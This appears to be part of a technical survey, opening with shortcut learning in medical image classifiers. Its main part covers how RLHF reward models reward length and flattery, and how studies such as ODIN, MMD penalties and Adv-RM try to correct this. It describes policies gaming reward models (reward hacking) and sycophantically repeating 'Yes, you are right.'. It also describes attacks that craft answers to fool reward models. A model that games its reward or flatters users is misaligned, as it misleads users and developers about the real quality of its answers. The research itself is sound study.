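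New equipment changes the images. Wiles and colleagues assume that an image depends on its attributes in the same way in training and testing, and that only the frequencies of the attributes change. A scanner not recorded as an attribute breaks this assumption. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* (2026) cites a classifier of kidney scans that did worse on other manufacturers' machines than on General Electric's. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, found losses of up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) at outside sites. It also describes a model whose AUC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with the help of generated training images. This fits the good results of CycleGAN but is a single case.

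Choosing the adversary's strength and other settings on validation images from the training hospital favours networks that use the shortcut, because those images contain it too. On coloured MNIST in DomainBed, invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain, outperformed standard training only when settings were chosen using labelled data from the test domain. It then scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for standard training. When settings were chosen on the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%.

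Choosing the network with the least demographic information does not need such data, but it requires labels for the demographic attribute and covers only that attribute. Collecting some local data may be simpler. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier would be to label a small set of cartoons. A hospital could likewise test a classifier on its own labelled images before using it. In 2024, according to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers of clinical AI to test their models on data from outside sites.

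## Separating answer quality from length in language-model reward models

Developers train many chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that reproduces their choices. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, r the score and σ the logistic function. The chatbot, called the *policy*, then trains to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

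If people choose the longer answer more often, the reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. The target label is which answer is better, and length is the bias attribute. Unlike the labels in the pet photographs, these labels may be wrong, since a person may choose a long answer only because it looks thorough. When a policy earns high scores without giving better answers, this is called *reward hacking*.

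### How closely the scores follow length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score and length | Average length before and after RLHF | Score gain not explained by length |
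|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored barely higher after training, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

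The bias ratios of 56% to 63% are far below the 95% that Müller and Berens used, yet the scores follow length closely. The reward models' confidence remained low on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Apparently, a weak cue can dominate when the true cue is hard to learn.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the original chatbot in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave longer texts than the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

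Rebalancing had mixed results. The researchers removed pairs until the longer and the shorter answer won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09, and the judges preferred the new policy's shorter answers to those of ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

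### Two output heads on shared features

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep all the pairs and change the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and answer into a vector of features and computes the score with one linear layer, the *head*. ODIN has two heads on the same features, one for quality with weights W_Q and one for length with weights W_L. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

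- **Ranking:** the usual loss on pairs, with r_Q + r_L as the score.
- **Length:** |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation over a batch. Its minimum is −1, when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it.
- **Orthogonality:** |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, which is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions of the features.

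A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the last two losses, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

Suppose a short, correct answer gets 1.0 from the quality head and 0.3 from the length head, while a long, vague one gets 0.2 and 1.5. The sums are 1.3 and 1.7, so the full model gives the long answer a 60% chance of being preferred. If a person did choose the long answer, the length head already accounts for the choice, so training on that choice changes the quality head little. Without the length head, the short answer scores 0.8 points higher and has a 69% chance of being preferred.

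"Disentangled" here refers to two scores computed from shared features. Chen and colleagues also intend the orthogonality loss to help separate quality and length into perpendicular subspaces of those features. ODIN uses neither an adversary network nor a worst-case search. The features still contain information about length, but this leakage is harmless if the quality head does not use it.

Chen and colleagues trained on 22,065 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. *ODIN* reports accuracy separately for the test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer (about 66%) and for the rest.

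| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears and accuracy barely changes. But judging from the last two columns, the one-headed model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN still did so in about 73%, more often than people preferred the longer answer.

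This may be because the correlation mostly compares answers to different prompts. Suppose the two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, and the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length over all four answers is zero, but the policy still gains a point on either prompt by writing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating their correlations among answers to the same prompt.

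### The policy trained with ODIN

The quality head nevertheless produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original Vicuna's on 300 prompts from LIMA, a separate collection. The *win score* is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons, so 150 wins and 90 losses out of 300 would give 70.

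GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so a higher win score could reflect length rather than quality. The researchers therefore trained many policies with different settings and compared the best score each method reached at each average length. ODIN's best policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens upwards (Vicuna's own answers average 220). The ordinary policies were tuned more extensively, including with an explicit length penalty and a cap on the reward.

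Eight students also compared answers from policies whose answers had similar average lengths, on 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN's policies at each length, most clearly at 260 tokens. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 34.6% with ODIN, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% with the ordinary reward model. Scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed.

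These comparisons used prompts from a new source and answers from newly trained policies. This makes the evidence stronger than that from most of the reshuffled image tests, although it covers only one small chatbot and one bias attribute.

### Penalising dependence on length, flattery and other attributes

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a score that would stay the same if only the bias attribute of an answer changed. Such a score has to be independent of the attribute, so they penalise dependence. They sort answers into bins, by length for example, and add to the ranking loss

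λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

summed over all pairs of bins. MMD is the measure that Müller and Berens applied to two subspaces, where it could not detect dependence. Here it compares the scores of short and long answers, so it does measure whether the scores depend on length. It does an adversary's job without a second network, because a formula replaces the search for a function that tells the bins apart. The method does not divide the representation into parts, so it is disentangled only in the loose sense that the score should not vary with the attribute.

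The *unconditional* version compares all answers, while the *conditional* version compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other, much as Zhang and colleagues' adversary uses the target label.

One experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Each prompt contained a question and the user's uncertain answer. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. After PPO, they generated 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

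This effect is large after policy optimisation, but the user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the experiment measures how often the policy repeats a phrase. It does not test whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

In a second experiment, the policy classified reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the shift the concept causes in predictions, so 0 is best.

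| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias everywhere, but its accuracy on IMDB was not far above chance, and a classifier that guesses at random has no bias. Wang and colleagues do not establish what causes this trade-off.

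In the length experiment, both versions won more comparisons at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. In a third experiment, on demographic attributes such as race and age, the conditional penalty lowered an average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.084, and the unconditional penalty lowered it to 0.058.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

ODIN and the penalties require someone to name the bias attribute. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead search for any answer that a reward model wrongly scores highly. This is worst-case training, and it involves no disentangling. Their method, Adv-RM, proceeds as follows:

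1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that maximise R₁ − λR₂. R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from a second reward model, and λ is about 10. R₁ must also exceed the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt.
2. Keep the answers for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high.
3. Pair each one with a good ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as preferred.
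4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, train a new reward model, and repeat the whole procedure once.

With λ = 10, the attacker's objective is 21 for an answer that scores 1 and −2, and −17 for one that scores 3 and 2. The search therefore favors answers whose two scores disagree, much as BiasAdv favored images that fooled one network but not another.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of sampled cases for Skywork 27B, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. The attacks exposed flaws that few people would have thought to list as bias attributes: Skywork 27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

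On RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs, retraining raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The difference was clearer in policy training, where the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In a simulated setting, Adv-RM made the best policy only slightly better, and the main gain was that the policy's quality did not decline with further training. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

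The search misses errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Length bias could easily be such an error, since two models trained on similar preferences may both score long answers too highly. Answers grew little longer in the simulated experiment, but if the second model also had a strong length bias, the attacker would not be rewarded for exposing it.

### Why optimisation is a harder test

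A fixed test set contains answers that existing writers or chatbots happened to produce. A policy moves towards whatever scores highest, however rare it was before. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score by 2 points, and β = 0.2. The trick multiplies the answer's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so 96% of the trained policy's answers will contain it. In a test set of 1,000 ordinary answers, the same error would affect about one.

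Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can increase another. They trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

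They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish three outcomes: a successful correction, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that makes answers worse. This holds even when the true quality of every answer in the set is known, because the outcomes differ only in the answers that the optimised policy later produces. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none was published with the evidence needed to confirm success. They advise optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.

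*Best-of-N sampling* is a form of optimisation that takes less compute, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it alongside fixed test sets.

Some other recent results come from fixed benchmarks and need this caution. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses how well the prompt can be predicted from the answer as an extra training signal for relevance. It reports a 3.6% improvement on RewardBench for a 9-billion-parameter model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares a rule for reweighting training pairs with a simpler control that reweights them by length alone. The control also raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, another fixed benchmark, so a higher score there can come partly from correcting for length.

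### When longer answers are better

Singhal and colleagues note that length can be a legitimate sign of quality, because a longer answer may contain more information. In that case, forcing the score to be uncorrelated with length limits how well it can track quality, as described earlier for correlated attributes. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 with quality. The best such score equals quality minus half of length, both measured in standard deviations. This score is biased against length, because it ranks the longer of two equally good answers lower.

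ODIN's test results may show part of this drawback. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and rose by 6.1 points on the others. We cannot tell from the preference labels how many of the pairs that ODIN newly got wrong contained a longer answer that really was better.

Two approaches avoid treating all variation in length as an error. One, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to identify attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then generates pairs of answers that differ in one of these attributes, and other pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and count as ties. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes in advance.

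*One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that earlier attempts to separate length from quality often overcorrect. Its narrower goal is for length to make no difference to the scores of equally correct answers. Mathematics questions allow a direct test because one can shorten or lengthen an answer without changing whether it is right. A reward model fails if it scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one because of its length.
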